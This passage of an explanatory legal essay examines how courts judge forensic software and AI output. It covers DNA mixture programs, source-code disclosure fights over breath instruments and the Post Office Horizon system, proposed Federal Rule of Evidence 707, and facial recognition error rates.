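Justice Gopee denied a hearing, reasoning that miscounting the contributors affects the weight of the evidence, not the general acceptance of STRmix. Bright and colleagues would probably not be worried, because they found that counting too few people tends to exclude real contributors. They saw a risk of implicating non-contributors only from counting too many. But for six of their 20 highest false ratios, the laboratory had counted too few people. All six were below 135,000, so Chartelain's ratio of 1.15 million would still be hard to explain as chance.

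A similar argument succeeded in *United States v. Ortiz*. Criminal Legal News reports that the analyst had counted five contributors, but a defense expert showed good reason to think there were at least six. Nobody had validated STRmix for that many, and the judge excluded the result.

The Third Circuit was less demanding in *Anderson*, decided in March 2026. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for his DNA being on it. Judge Bove noted that one study had tested the program on mixtures with up to ten contributors, which were more complex than the mixture on the gun. His opinion doesn't give the amount of DNA on the gun or the share attributed to Anderson, so a reader can't tell whether the sample was within the tested range on either measure. Five other programs had given similar ratios from the same data. Their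 agreement makes a coding error in TrueAllele a less likely explanation for the result, but an error in the data could have affected all six programs.

Anderson relied on *United States v. Russell* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit drew on NIST's draft. Bove was unpersuaded, partly because NIST had since dropped the concern about criteria and partly because the trial judge in *Russell* had held no hearing. He addressed the missing public data by writing that reliability under *Daubert* had never depended on additional outside review.

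Bove also accepted that TrueAllele's error rate was very low. He cited the Virginia study's 0.005% and an estimate by the government's expert that, for a ratio as high as Anderson's, the rate was about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can have observed such a rate, since the Virginia study would have had to be about 48 million times larger for the expected number of errors to reach one. Cybergenetics (2026) gives a similar figure in slides about a seven-person mixture, where the ratio was 98,000 and supposedly only one person in 119 million would match as strongly. Such figures must come from the program's model or another extrapolation. If the model is wrong for a particular sample, the likelihood ratio and the error rate calculated from it can both be wrong.

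## Source code, raw data and the defendant's right to test the machine

A validation study can miss a mistake that appears only in unusual cases, or one that a programmer introduces after the study ends. A defendant who suspects such a mistake may ask to read the source code, run the program on his own samples, or see a log of its known errors or the raw data behind his result. Most of the litigation has been about source code.

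### The reading the Alcotest lost

New Jersey's courts first judged the Alcotest breath instrument without seeing its source code. Draeger, the manufacturer, would not disclose the code, so Michael Patrick King, a retired judge, had to rely on tests with samples of known strength. After four months of testimony, he found the instrument reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back so that two independent testers could examine the code. In the court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), Justice Hoens conceded that if a device measures known samples correctly, "one might argue that it matters little" how it does so. The court still wanted the code reviewed because defendants' constitutional rights were at stake.

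Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified the one fault that could produce a wrong result. The Alcotest normally takes two breath samples, measures each by infrared light and by fuel cell, and reports the lowest of the four readings. If the samples disagree too much, it takes a third, which makes six readings, but the programmer had reserved memory for only four. The software then corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second sample. If that was the lowest acceptable reading, the instrument reported the next lowest.

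Suppose the first breath gives readings far from the others, while the second and third give .082 and .083 by infrared and .079 and .081 by fuel cell. New Jersey drops the third decimal, so the .079 should produce a result of .07, below the legal limit. The faulty software would leave out the .079 and report .08.

The tests with known samples had not revealed this fault, though they could have if someone had fed the instrument a series of samples that disagreed and checked the final figure. The court thought that up to 5% of drivers might ordinarily need a third breath, but nobody counted how many results were wrong. The state had also doubled the permitted disagreement between breaths, which made third breaths rarer and the fault harder to notice. Because the printout listed all six readings correctly, the court could order the state to recalculate every three-breath result instead of discarding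 them all.

The programmer revealed another feature that both independent testers had missed. To compensate for aging fuel cells, the software can raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. If the infrared reading is .080 and the fuel-cell reading is .072, the software could raise the fuel-cell reading to .074. The court accepted this adjustment because old cells read too low, and ordered calibration every six months instead of every year so that instruments would need less adjustment. But several witnesses had praised the Alcotest for making two independent measurements, and agreement between the measurements is weaker evidence of accuracy if the software moves one toward the other.

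A defense expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, most of which the court dismissed as matters of style. But it ordered the state to arrange for the instrument to shut down again after a catastrophic error, a function that had been disabled. From then on, only Draeger could change the code, every printout had to show the software version, and the state had to give detailed public notice of revisions. Draeger also had to offer training to defense lawyers. The court declined to appoint an independent software house to review future versions, so its confidence in the code is based on the versions the experts read.

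Defendants still could not test an Alcotest themselves. Seton Hall Law's *Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010) reports that Draeger refused to sell one for independent testing and that the state's contract prohibited reverse engineering.

### The breaths Minnesota's instrument rejected

Drivers in Minnesota obtained orders for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN in more than 4,200 cases. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings in Implied Consent Matters* (2012) describes what they found in the code, which ran to 1,113 printed pages. A company the drivers hired to analyze the code concluded that the instrument gave valid measurements. Another of their experts spent six and a half hours with the code at the manufacturer's premises in Kentucky, but the trial judge, Jerome Abrams, thought the expert's experiments were poorly documented. Abrams held that the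 code did not make the instrument's numerical results unreliable.

One version of the software wrongly rejected some breaths. If a driver blew very hard, the software raised the required volume of air from 1.1 liters to about 1.8 and could label an adequate sample "deficient". Police could then charge the driver with refusing the test. The state laboratory had begun emailing the manufacturer about the problem in 2006, before the state disclosed the code. The laboratory's scientists tested the instrument and decided that the error occurred only when someone blew "exorbitantly hard".

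The official approval process had not stopped police stations from using this version, and the ruling does not give the number of drivers affected. Abrams excluded the version's reports of deficient samples unless other evidence showed that the software had not caused them. The state supreme court upheld his rulings, including one that barred drivers from raising the rejected code arguments again at their own trials. Three justices dissented in part, pointing out that the instrument might not detect interference from a nearby cell phone, which could matter in a particular case. The majority replied that drivers could still present evidence about phones, and did not rule out arguments based on new discoveries about the code.

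### The DNA data New York's program dropped

New York City's medical examiner developed its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and validated it on 439 mixtures. For more than five years, the agency refused to let defense experts examine the code, even if a court ordered them to keep it secret. *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agency took FST offline shortly after introducing it in April 2011 and added a new function. This function ignored data from any locus where the alleles in the sample had a combined frequency of 97% or more in any of four reference populations, even if that locus helped the defendant.

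The agency did not report the change to the state commission that had approved FST. An official later said reporting it was unnecessary because the change did not affect the program's methodology.

Defense lawyers suspected a problem before they saw the code. In 2012, after litigation, they obtained the validation data on paper. In an account published by CSAFE, they describe writing their own version of FST's method and running it on those data. Its answers often matched FST's but sometimes differed, and they could not work out why. Judge Valerie Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. Defense experts then found the function. Caproni later unsealed the code at the request of the news organization ProPublica, which published it.

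The agency made the change after its validation study, so the study could not have caught it. Matthews and colleagues ran the program with and without the function, which affected 104 of the 439 mixtures. In 36 of 1,245 comparisons with real contributors, the function changed the verbal label, such as "strong support", that the laboratory attached to the likelihood ratio. The researchers also compared 40 affected mixtures with 700 non-contributors each, and the label changed in 115 of those 28,000 comparisons. In four of them, a correct exclusion became a false inclusion, and in five, a false inclusion became a correct exclusion.

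Their tables show a total of 23 false inclusions in this test both with and without the function. A laboratory that compared only the false positive rates before and after the change would have missed that the function changed which people the program wrongly included. These tests don't show how many results changed in the roughly 1,350 investigations that used FST.

### The coding fault found in Queensland

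Software tests cannot cover every combination of circumstances. In December 2014, Queensland's health department brought a case to the South Australian laboratory that had helped develop STRmix, and the case exposed a coding fault in the software. The fault arose in mixtures that analysts attributed to three or four people, when one known contributor and the suspect could account for all the clear peaks. That can happen if an analyst counts one person too many. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes* acknowledges that developmental validation had not specifically tested these circumstances.

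According to STRmix (2016), the South Australian laboratory found the conditions for the fault in 15 of about 17,000 calculations, and all 15 had overstated the evidence against the defendant. Correction lowered one ratio from about 13 million to 500,000 and another from 2 down to 1, which favors neither side. Some of these differences may come from the program's random sampling. New Zealand's institute found that seven of about 3,700 profiles needed review. Brisbane's *Courier-Mail* reported 60 affected criminal cases in Queensland. STRmix said the newspaper had made factual errors, but its statement gave no figure for Queensland.

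The company's public list now covers 15 coding faults. A laboratory found the earliest by repeating calculations by hand. Another fault occurred when a count of iterations exceeded 2,147,483,647, the largest number the software could store. Developers corrected it in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient.

### Who may see the code

*Discovery of Breathalyzer Source Code in DUI Prosecutions* explains that most American states that considered the question refused defendants access to the code because the manufacturer, not the prosecution, possessed it. Minnesota was a rare exception, but even there, a 2009 ruling required defendants to show that the code would help them, which is hard to do before anyone has reviewed it. One man succeeded because he had offered evidence of what an analysis could reveal, while another failed, according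 to MPR News' *Court allows challenge to breathalyzer's reliability* (2009).

DNA software companies have also claimed trade secrecy to avoid disclosing their code. In 2015, a California appeals court reversed an order to disclose TrueAllele's code in a murder case, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, because the defendant had not shown that he needed it. In *Wakefield*, the case with the ratio of 5.88 billion, New York's highest court rejected the argument that withholding the code violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses.

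In her 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognize any trade-secret privilege. Judges can already refuse irrelevant requests and order experts who see the code to keep it confidential. Defendants are also seldom the company's competitors. The best objection is that leaks happen and a company can't undo them, but that supports strict conditions on viewing the code more than a refusal to show it.

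The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey took a similar view in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. Perlin, the program's inventor, testified that the code was a trade secret. The judges ordered prosecutors to let a defense expert examine the code before the hearing on whether TrueAllele was generally accepted. Judge Fasciale wrote that "software is not immune from error," as quoted in Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, and STRmix (2021) complained that briefs supporting Pickett had misdescribed its errors.

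Developers reply that testing is the scientific way to assess software. Cybergenetics said in a court declaration that none of TrueAllele's validation studies had needed the source code. The company also says, in *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration in New Jersey TrueAllele source code* (2021), that defendants may run the program free of charge and inspect the code under a protective order. Perlin has estimated that one person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read all the code. Defense lawyers dispute this, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). An expert looking for a particular kind of mistake would presumably not need to read every line.

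The Third Circuit accepted the developers' argument in *Anderson* and rejected the defendant's demand for the code. The argument is sound on typical accuracy, which reading code cannot measure well, but weaker on whether the program in use is the one that passed the tests, or whether an untested combination of inputs will make it fail. The dispute continued in *State v. Caneiro*, a New Jersey case about STRmix. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* argues that tests on known samples cannot replace verification, which means checking that the code does what its designers specified. The State answered that the "sheer volume of ground truth testing" was enough.

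Representative Mark Takano introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in Congress in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The bill would stop companies from using trade secret claims to withhold evidence from criminal defendants, and would have NIST set testing standards for forensic software. None of the three versions became law.

### German speed cameras

German courts presume that a speed camera measured correctly if the national metrology institute has approved the model and police have calibrated it and followed the instructions. Since a 1993 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, a judge may accept the reading, less a standard tolerance, unless there are specific signs of an error. Drivers often needed the camera's data to look for such signs, but the authorities kept that data outside the case file.

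In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the right to a fair trial can entitle a driver to relevant information outside the file. The driver has to ask in time, specify the information and show how it might bear on the defense. The court kept the presumption, so a judge still does not have to investigate an approved camera until the driver identifies a problem.

This right is of little use if the camera does not store the raw data. Saarland's constitutional court ruled in 2019 that a reading from such a camera was unusable. Drivers elsewhere asked the Federal Constitutional Court for the same protection, but in 2023 it rejected their complaints because they had not shown that the constitution requires the authorities to keep such data. Type-approved cameras can also give wrong readings. In 2021 the manufacturer of one, the Leivtec XV3, asked police to stop using it after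 outside experts obtained wrong speeds in their own tests.

### Horizon and the English presumption

English law once required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they used its records. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice, and courts went back to presuming that computers work unless there is evidence that they don't.

This presumption helped the Post Office prosecute the people who ran its branches. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed shortfalls they could not explain. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. To rebut the presumption, defendants needed evidence of faults in Horizon, but most of that evidence was in Fujitsu's records.

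When a group of branch managers sued the Post Office, it resisted disclosing Fujitsu's Known Error Log, partly by arguing that it did not control the log, much as American prosecutors had said they did not possess the breath-instrument code. Experts for the two sides eventually used the log and Fujitsu's incident reports to compile a table of 29 suspected bugs. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

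From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice took evidence on how to change the presumption. It suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages and breathalyser readouts, from the change. The Alcotest's lost reading is a reason to be wary of that exemption.

### Which kind of access found the most

Error logs revealed the most faults by count, because of Horizon's 29 suspected bugs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Horizon was much larger than a breath instrument and a log lists only faults already noticed. But a log is easy to search, and it can show that the other side knew of a fault and didn't disclose it.

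Among the forensic tools, running the program and questioning its results exposed more faults than reading the code did. People noticed the Intoxilyzer's rejected breaths, the Leivtec's wrong speeds, the Queensland fault and the discrepancy in FST's results this way. Reading the code explained the FST discrepancy and exposed the Alcotest's lost reading, which years of ordinary use might never have revealed. But an expert can read the code and still miss something important, as both independent testers did with the Alcotest.

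Raw data revealed fewer faults in these cases but were the most useful for correcting results. New Jersey could recalculate its three-breath tests only because the Alcotest had printed every reading. Raw data are also the only one of the four specific to the defendant's own case. A log or a code review may show that a machine sometimes makes a particular mistake, but a driver needs his own readings to find out whether it made that mistake in his test.

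## Whether an AI system must be explained before a court admits its output

A defendant who obtains a program's code still needs someone who can work out how the program reached its result, and even the developers of a trained neural network may be unable to do that. No U.S. federal rule was written for this problem. The committee that drafts the evidence rules has been studying it since 2023, and its main proposal is a new Rule 707. The committee has had to decide whether good test results can replace an explanation, as courts had to for drug dogs and fingerprint examiners.

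### Output without an expert

When an expert bases an opinion on an AI program, the judge checks the program's reliability under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony. But a party may instead call a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer, or submit a written certificate without a witness. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee, explains that Rule 702 does not clearly apply in those cases. The party may then have to meet only the lower standard for authentication, so it could gain by not calling an expert.

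On August 15, 2025, the committee published a proposed two-sentence rule for comment, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. The first sentence would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a witness would count as expert testimony. The second would exempt "simple scientific instruments".

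### Three comments in favor, 27 against

The committee received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the proposed rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* gives one argument in favor, that AI output often works like expert testimony and should meet the same standard.

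The Justice Department opposed a rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI output without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert if they did. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) had looked for a case in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert and found none.

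Nicole Owens, the federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but if police feed it into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the tool's output replaces an analyst's interpretation. Her experience is more informative than a search for published rulings, because judges seldom write opinions about evidence that nobody challenged.

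Many critics objected to the wording. In its *Rule 707 Comment* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law group, called the aim "certainly understandable" but argued that the phrase "machine-generated evidence" did not match it. Read literally, the phrase covers faxes and emails.

Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Roth, the law professor who wrote *Machine Testimony*, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, since the rule would only add a condition. But the rule might still encourage the practice if it made more lawyers aware of the option.

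The hearing witness also wanted separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". Capra, the committee's reporter, advised against this because courts would then apply one test to a program when an expert relied on it and another to the same program when no expert did.

### The redraft of May 2026

Capra gave the committee three options for requiring experts. The strictest would have required an expert at trial, available for cross-examination, which would have made Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702. The second would have required an expert only when the party was persuading the judge that the system was reliable. The committee preferred the third, under which a party "ordinarily" needs an expert to persuade the judge, but "in exceptional circumstances" can use other proof. Roth read this version as allowing the expert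 to submit a written statement instead of testifying.

The redraft also changed "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" and required a party to give the other side reasonable notice. It replaced the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts a judge can accept as beyond reasonable dispute. Capra's example was a distance from Google Maps.

The definition of AI comes from a 2020 statute and covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. It is hard to tell whether this includes breath instruments or DNA software such as STRmix, which estimates the probability of different genotypes. Shapiro raised a similar concern about common forensic tools that combine AI with other technology.

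### Systems that nobody can explain

The redraft itself does not mention unexplained systems, but the committee's explanatory note states that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should "in most cases" find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can avoid that finding by showing "through an expert" how the machine was trained and establishing, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

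This exception could cover most of the systems that courts should admit. Developers of a neural network can usually describe how they trained it, and careful developers will have tested it. The presumption would then mainly exclude systems that nobody has tested well, which a judge should exclude even if their developers can explain them. In effect, performance can substitute for an explanation of the result under the note, although the note gives no figure for a low error rate.

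The committee attributes the problem to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is misleading because people write the training procedure. A judge who relies on the note might also think unexplained systems are unusual, when training a neural network normally produces them.

The note also compares AI with experts who rely on experience and must explain how that experience leads to their conclusion. Courts have not always enforced that requirement strictly. The firearms examiner in *Abruquah* could not give the smallest number of matching marks he had relied on, and in 2023 most courts still let examiners like him link a bullet to a gun. An AI system with a good validation study could face a harder test under this note than he did.

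The committee became more cautious as it revised the note. The passage on unexplained systems in Furman (2025), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, lacked the words "through an expert". An article by committee member John Siffert and two colleagues, reprinted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers, quotes different wording from November 2025, which described the standards as "difficult to meet" without an expert and "sometimes impossible". By May 2026, "sometimes" had become "ordinarily". A suggested jury instruction had warned against assuming that machine evidence was reliable "or unreliable", but the later version omits those two words.

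Under the note, a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are adequate, including whether the training data represent the population in the case;
- whether testers have validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it, for example through research licenses; and
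- whether the opposing party has received enough information about "how and why the process works", comparable to what a human expert would disclose.

A party could answer the first four questions about a system that nobody can explain. Those questions also address complaints about earlier detectors, such as Draeger's refusal to sell an Alcotest for independent testing and the large part TrueAllele's founder played in its validation studies.

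If a system has proved accurate on a large sample of people like the defendant, a judge has less need to know whose data the developers trained it on. Without such a test, representative training data suggest that the system may work but don't show that it does.

### Two experts and their tools

Capra argues that judges already apply Rule 702 well when an expert uses AI, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers include two examples. In one, *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded the work of a damages expert who had used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how the first tool, Derwent, calculated its scores. He understood the second, IPlytics, but had given all its factors equal weight without a reason. One factor was the number of inventors named on a patent, which the court considered a "dubious" sign of the patent's value.

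The second tool failed because the expert could explain it, much as the tire expert's stated rule had helped his opponents in *Kumho Tire*.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court heard from an expert who had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He could not remember what he had typed or say which sources the program had used. When the court entered its own prompt several times, Copilot gave a different figure each time.

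Neither ruling settles whether to admit output from an unexplained tool that has performed well in tests. The court in *Weber* had no evidence that Copilot was reliable, and the expert in *Jackson* could not defend his scores any other way. Capra suggested that the committee consider an "explainable-enough" standard, which two writers on international criminal investigations had proposed. Under that standard, investigators would record which tools they used and make their method as reproducible as they could. Such a record would have helped in *Weber*, but it would not explain why the program gave its answer.

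### A stalled federal rule

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided that the redraft had changed enough to need a second round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. Furman recommended no action for the time being. Any version of the rule was then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The committee wanted to hear from AI specialists and trial lawyers first. The Judicial Conference of the United States (2026) announced a meeting in Boston on October 15. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) represents corporations and defense lawyers in debates over court rules. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the purpose of the October symposium as deciding whether Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable.

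In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" proposed Rule 707. The obstacles included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI. If the committee shelves the rule, federal judges will have to decide for themselves whether AI output offered without an expert must meet Rule 702.

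### Utah, Louisiana and Ontario

Utah lawmakers added a Rule 707 to the state's rules of evidence without waiting for the federal committee (Utah Legislature's *Joint Resolution Amending Rules of Evidence to Address Machine-Generated Evidence* (2026)). The rule took effect on March 6, 2026, after two-thirds of the members of each house approved it (Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026)). It was already in force when the state courts' evidence committee discussed it in April (Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026)).

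Louisiana's Act 250 requires a party to disclose that AI generated an exhibit or that someone altered it, according to Mondaq's *AI Meets the Courtroom* (2025). This helps a court detect fakes, which is a different problem from whether a program's genuine output is correct.

Ontario is preparing rules on AI-generated evidence in civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, inputs and prompts, and to provide evidence that it is valid and reliable. Prompts may reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the party would not automatically have to disclose them. But Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that drafted the rules, warned that "if you don't, we may not admit the evidence".

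American courts could treat trade secrets the same way. A company could keep its code or training data confidential, but a party that relied on the company's program would risk having the evidence excluded.

### A program that is wrong 1% of the time

Legal scholars disagree about whether a court should ask for more than good performance. Their arguments are easier to compare on a single case.

Suppose a man receives a threatening phone call, and the police use a program to compare the recording with a suspect's voice. The program reports that the speaker is the same. Researchers have tested it on 500 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 500 pairs from different speakers, and it made five mistakes in each group, an error rate of 1%. It gives no reasons for its results, and its developers cannot provide any.

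In their 2019 article *Beyond the Witness*, Edward Cheng and Alexander Nunn argue that evidence law focuses too much on witnesses. Much modern evidence comes from a process, such as a machine or a company's record-keeping system, and cross-examining one person reveals little about whether the process works. They want the law to give the opposing side better ways to examine the process itself.

Under this approach, the defendant can contest a lot without knowing how the program works. With five mistakes in 500 pairs from different speakers, the true false positive rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The rate could also be higher for some kinds of recording. If 50 of those pairs came from noisy phone lines and all five mistakes were among them, the program was wrong on 10% of the noisy pairs, and the threatening call may have been noisy too.

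The defendant can also ask how the police came to suspect him. If they compared the call with 1,000 recorded voices, the program would probably match about ten strangers. Even if the caller was among the 1,000, a match would be correct only about 9% of the time.

The defendant has a harder time arguing that the program made a particular mistake on his recording. The program might, for example, respond to the sound of a certain phone model rather than the voice, just as some explosives dogs may have learned to detect marker pens. If the defense thinks of this possibility and has access to the program, it can record several people on that phone and see whether the program matches them. Such a test can expose a bad reason for a match that nobody could have found by reading the code.

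### Dogs and policing algorithms

*Florida v. Harris*, which accepted controlled tests as evidence of a drug dog's reliability, seems to support trusting programs based on their performance too. The law professor Michael Rich considered this comparison in a 2016 article on algorithms that identify people likely to be committing crimes. He thought an officer would still have to weigh the program's prediction with everything else the officer knew.

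The comparison with drug dogs works better for some programs than for others. Nobody can follow how a dog's nose processes a smell, but a judge knows what the dog is supposed to detect and why the smell of drugs at a car door suggests drugs inside. The voice program's match also has an obvious connection with the crime. When a program flags a house because of the residents' purchases and travel, there is no such connection for a judge to examine, even if the program's predictions are equally accurate.

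Kiel Brennan-Marquez argues in *Plausible Cause* (2017) that police must be able to explain why the facts suggest wrongdoing, and that a high success rate is not enough. Explanations used to be the main way to keep searches accurate, so courts rarely had to ask whether they served any other purpose. A program can now be accurate without explaining its output. He thinks judges should still demand explanations because a search can be objectionable for reasons other than the chance of error.

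Suppose the house-flagging program is right 99% of the time but relies heavily on donations to a mosque. If the judge and the resident see only the success rate, neither can object to the use of donations. The argument helps the defendant less in the voice case, because he can understand why a match would point to him and disputes whether the match is correct.

Requiring an explanation may also lead police to search more innocent people, if they have to ignore an accurate program and rely on officers' stated suspicions. In Bentley's case, the officers chose cars well and the dog added little, but a court can't assume officers will always do better than an unexplained tool.

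### Whether the program needs to be opaque

In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that courts often don't have to choose between accuracy and a model people can understand. Developers can build interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, and these may be just as accurate as opaque ones. Garrett and Rudin would require the government to justify using an opaque model in a criminal case.

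COMPAS, for example, is a commercial program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In earlier work, Rudin and colleagues found that a short rule based on age, sex and number of prior offenses predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The rule predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three.

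A defendant could challenge this rule in ways that he could not challenge a COMPAS score. He could show that the record lists an offense he did not commit, or argue that it is unfair to count his age against him. Errors in the input data are easy to miss when nobody can see how the program used that data.

The COMPAS example is less persuasive for the voice program. COMPAS uses a table of facts about a person, and simple rules often do well on such data. Speech and images are harder to describe in a few categories, and opaque neural networks have had a greater advantage with them. If an interpretable voice program had an error rate of 3%, a defendant who wanted reasons would have to accept a higher risk of a false match. Under Garrett and Rudin's approach, the prosecution would at least have to show that this trade-off exists.

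An interpretable program could report that the two voices share a way of pronouncing certain vowels. The defendant could then call a witness to say that most people from his town pronounce them that way. The program's report would also be better than a fingerprint examiner's list of matching features, because it would list the features the program used, while the examiner may have compiled the list after reaching a conclusion.

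### Questioning a machine

Roth's *Machine Testimony* offers a partial alternative to explanation. She compares machines with human witnesses, whose mistakes lawyers expose partly by finding out what else they have said. A defendant should similarly be able to see a program's other results and test it with different inputs. For example, if a program matches a recording to him, but matches only one half when he cuts the recording in two, the jury should hear about it.

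The draft note to Rule 707 similarly suggests that an opponent might challenge a system with "prior inconsistencies", as lawyers do with a person whose out-of-court statement is in evidence. This challenge works only if someone has kept the earlier results or the defendant can run the program again. It also can't reveal an error the program makes consistently.

The comparison with absent witnesses also raises the question of whether courts should treat statements by AI as hearsay, which they usually don't do with other machine output. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin took up this question in October 2026. Furman considers the hearsay rule a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

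The inability to cross-examine a program can also be an argument for applying the hearsay rule, since a lack of cross-examination is the usual reason for excluding hearsay. But the rule would be a crude way to handle the voice program, because unless an exception applied, the judge would exclude the match whether the program was wrong 1% of the time or 40%. If an exception did apply, the defendant would still need the test results to show the jury how often the program was wrong.

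## Applying the standards to single-purpose AI detectors

Like a drug dog, the voice program in that example answers one question, and a tester who knows the truth can check the answer. A general-purpose model is much harder to test this way because people can ask it almost anything. Facial recognition is a real single-purpose detector, and police use it heavily. British forces searched their national database with it more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024, as Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

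### Scores and thresholds

A facial recognition program turns each photo into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. If the similarity score reaches a chosen threshold, the program reports a match. Raising the threshold gives fewer false matches but more misses. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that developers choose their own scales, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that two photos show the same person.

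NIST has tested these programs for years. Companies submit them, and NIST runs them on its own photos and publishes the results. One test compares pairs of photos, with the threshold set so that a program wrongly matches one in a million pairs showing different people. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a program ranked 112th out of more than 350 failed to match about 1.1% of pairs of border photos showing the same person.

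In NIST's other test, programs search a database, which is closer to what police do. In July 2024 a program from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people in the database, at a threshold where 0.1% of searches for people not in it returned a false match (ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024)). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, says its newest program makes over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than the one it submitted in 2025.

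False match rates differ between groups much more than miss rates do. Most programs give more false matches for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and the very young. The gap varies by program. NIST estimates that one program confuses two West African women about 60 times as often as two Eastern European women, while another does so about four times as often. A police force normally uses one threshold for everybody, so a threshold that works well for one group can produce many false matches for another.

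### One in a million, ten million times

A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible, but a database search makes a great many comparisons. The expected number of false candidates is the size of the database multiplied by the false match rate:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the comparisons are independent, the chance that such a search returns no false candidate is about 1 in 22,000. If the offender is in the database and the program finds him, he is one of about 11 candidates. If he isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong. Limiting false candidates to one search in 1,000 would require a false match rate of about one in ten billion.

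This multiplication doesn't work for every program. NIST notes that some programs don't compare the photo with every face, and that their false matches may increase little or not at all as the database grows. A buyer therefore has to test the program on a database as large as the one police will use. NIST's largest test, with 12 million people, is big enough for many forces.

Many police searches don't use a threshold. The program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however poor the resemblance, and an officer chooses among them. When the offender isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. NEC's 0.1% false match rate doesn't apply to these searches.

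### From a candidate list to a witness

In November 2019 a man robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, and hit an employee with a pistol. Detectives sent a still from security video to a state intelligence center, which found no match but offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there chose a still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The New Jersey detectives put his photo in lineups with those of five other men. The employee picked Arteaga, and so did the store's manager, who had not seen the robbery but thought she had met the robber on another occasion.

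Vendor tests leave out almost all of this. Many of NIST's photos are good frontal portraits, and critics have complained that they are unlike real surveillance images. NIST replies that false match rates differ between demographic groups even with good photos, and accepts that poor photos cause more missed matches. Poor photos also seem to widen the gaps in false matches with some programs but not others.

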